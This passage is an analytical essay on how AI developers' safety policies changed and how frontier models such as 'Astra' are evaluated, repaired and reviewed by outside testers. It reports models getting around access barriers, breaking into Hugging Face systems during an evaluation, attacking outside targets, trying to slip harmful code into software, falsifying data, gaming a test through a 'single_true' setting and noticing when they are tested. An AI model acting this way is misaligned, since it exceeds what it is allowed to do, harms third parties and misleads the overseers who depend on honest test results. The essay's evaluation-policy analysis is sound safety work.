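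The February 2026 change was the largest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place. Version 3.4 requires a delay in narrower circumstances. For example, Anthropic must delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

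Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's old promise, and OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the reason for the change. "Critical" describes what Astra can do before safeguards, while "medium risk" described the danger a model presented, so we can't conclude that Astra broke the old limit. But the new standard is harder to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

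When a developer publishes dated changes with reasons, outsiders can see that a standard has changed, but not what the developer already knew about its next model. Anthropic (2026) also discloses that it sometimes fell short of the written requirements in the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and it replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others that it considered stronger. The new version of the policy allowed six months between rounds instead of three, to avoid rushed tests. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also shows how easily a developer can change a rule that it enforces on itself.

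### The case for repairing a model

The company in the flattery example loses almost nothing when it drops a steering strength. A frontier model takes far more work and computing power to build, and if it fails a test, the fault may lie in one safeguard that engineers can fix. Discarding the whole model after one failure would often be wasteful.

Such a rule could also leave people with a worse system. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model doing office work met a barrier, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Rejecting Astra because 19% was too high, and keeping Sol instead, would have left people with the model that tried this more often.

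OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how repair worked in practice. After agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It later "delayed parts of Astra's development and release while we strengthened and tested protections". Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop Astra while it works, and restricted access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The released candidate was therefore the model plus these safeguards.

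A single test can also be wrong. While reviewing one of the retired biology tests, OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had used the phrase "single_true" in a setting to infer that only one of five options was correct. On 22 September, almost three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health benchmark because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. A developer that never read its test records would miss such faults.

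Developers still need unused tests. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks to check that its repairs still work, but passing those tests is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks nobody has tried. Each round of repair and retesting also gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck. MacDermott's argument against training on a detector applies when engineers repair a model until it passes a particular test.

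OpenAI keeps some tests separate from training. Half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data, and it built two of its obedience tests after Astra's training ended. When Astra scored 100% on a public hacking benchmark, OpenAI suspected that the model already knew some of the vulnerabilities, so it built another set from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Prior exposure makes a model look more dangerous on a hacking test but can make it look safer on a test of refusals.

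A developer could combine repair with a final test that can block release. It would repair the model as often as necessary using ordinary tests, then freeze the model and its safeguards and run a test that nobody had used before. If the system failed, engineers could read the failures and continue the repair before running another final test on new material. The developer would keep the expensive model and lose only the used test and some time.

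### Who should hold the final test?

Outside evaluators can keep a final test secret, and they may also find problems that a developer's own tests miss, as happened with Astra. OpenAI ran very hard hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden target placed beside them. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In some runs it tried to get harmful code accepted into other people's software.

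The two results do not contradict each other, because the tests were different. The institute could not tell how much Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated affected its behaviour. But OpenAI's result of zero did not cover every way of leaving the assigned task. The card describes the institute's test without specifying a result that would have stopped the release.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, had only three days with what the card calls a "near-final, representative version". In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the time was short and Astra often mentioned that it was being tested.

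Anthropic requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out information important for judging the risk, or when the oversight trust asks for a review. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and, in the required reviews, publish their criticisms. They may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. Under the policy, Anthropic may later require the outside review to finish before the board's own review. The policy gives reviewers no power to block a release and does not have them hold a sealed test.

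A sealed outside test with an agreed pass mark would suit harms that people can count, such as harmful answers to dangerous requests, if the evaluator got the frozen system and enough time. Nobody yet knows which score would be safe for sabotage or deception. An evaluator could still hold those tests and publish the results, but somebody would have to judge what the results mean.
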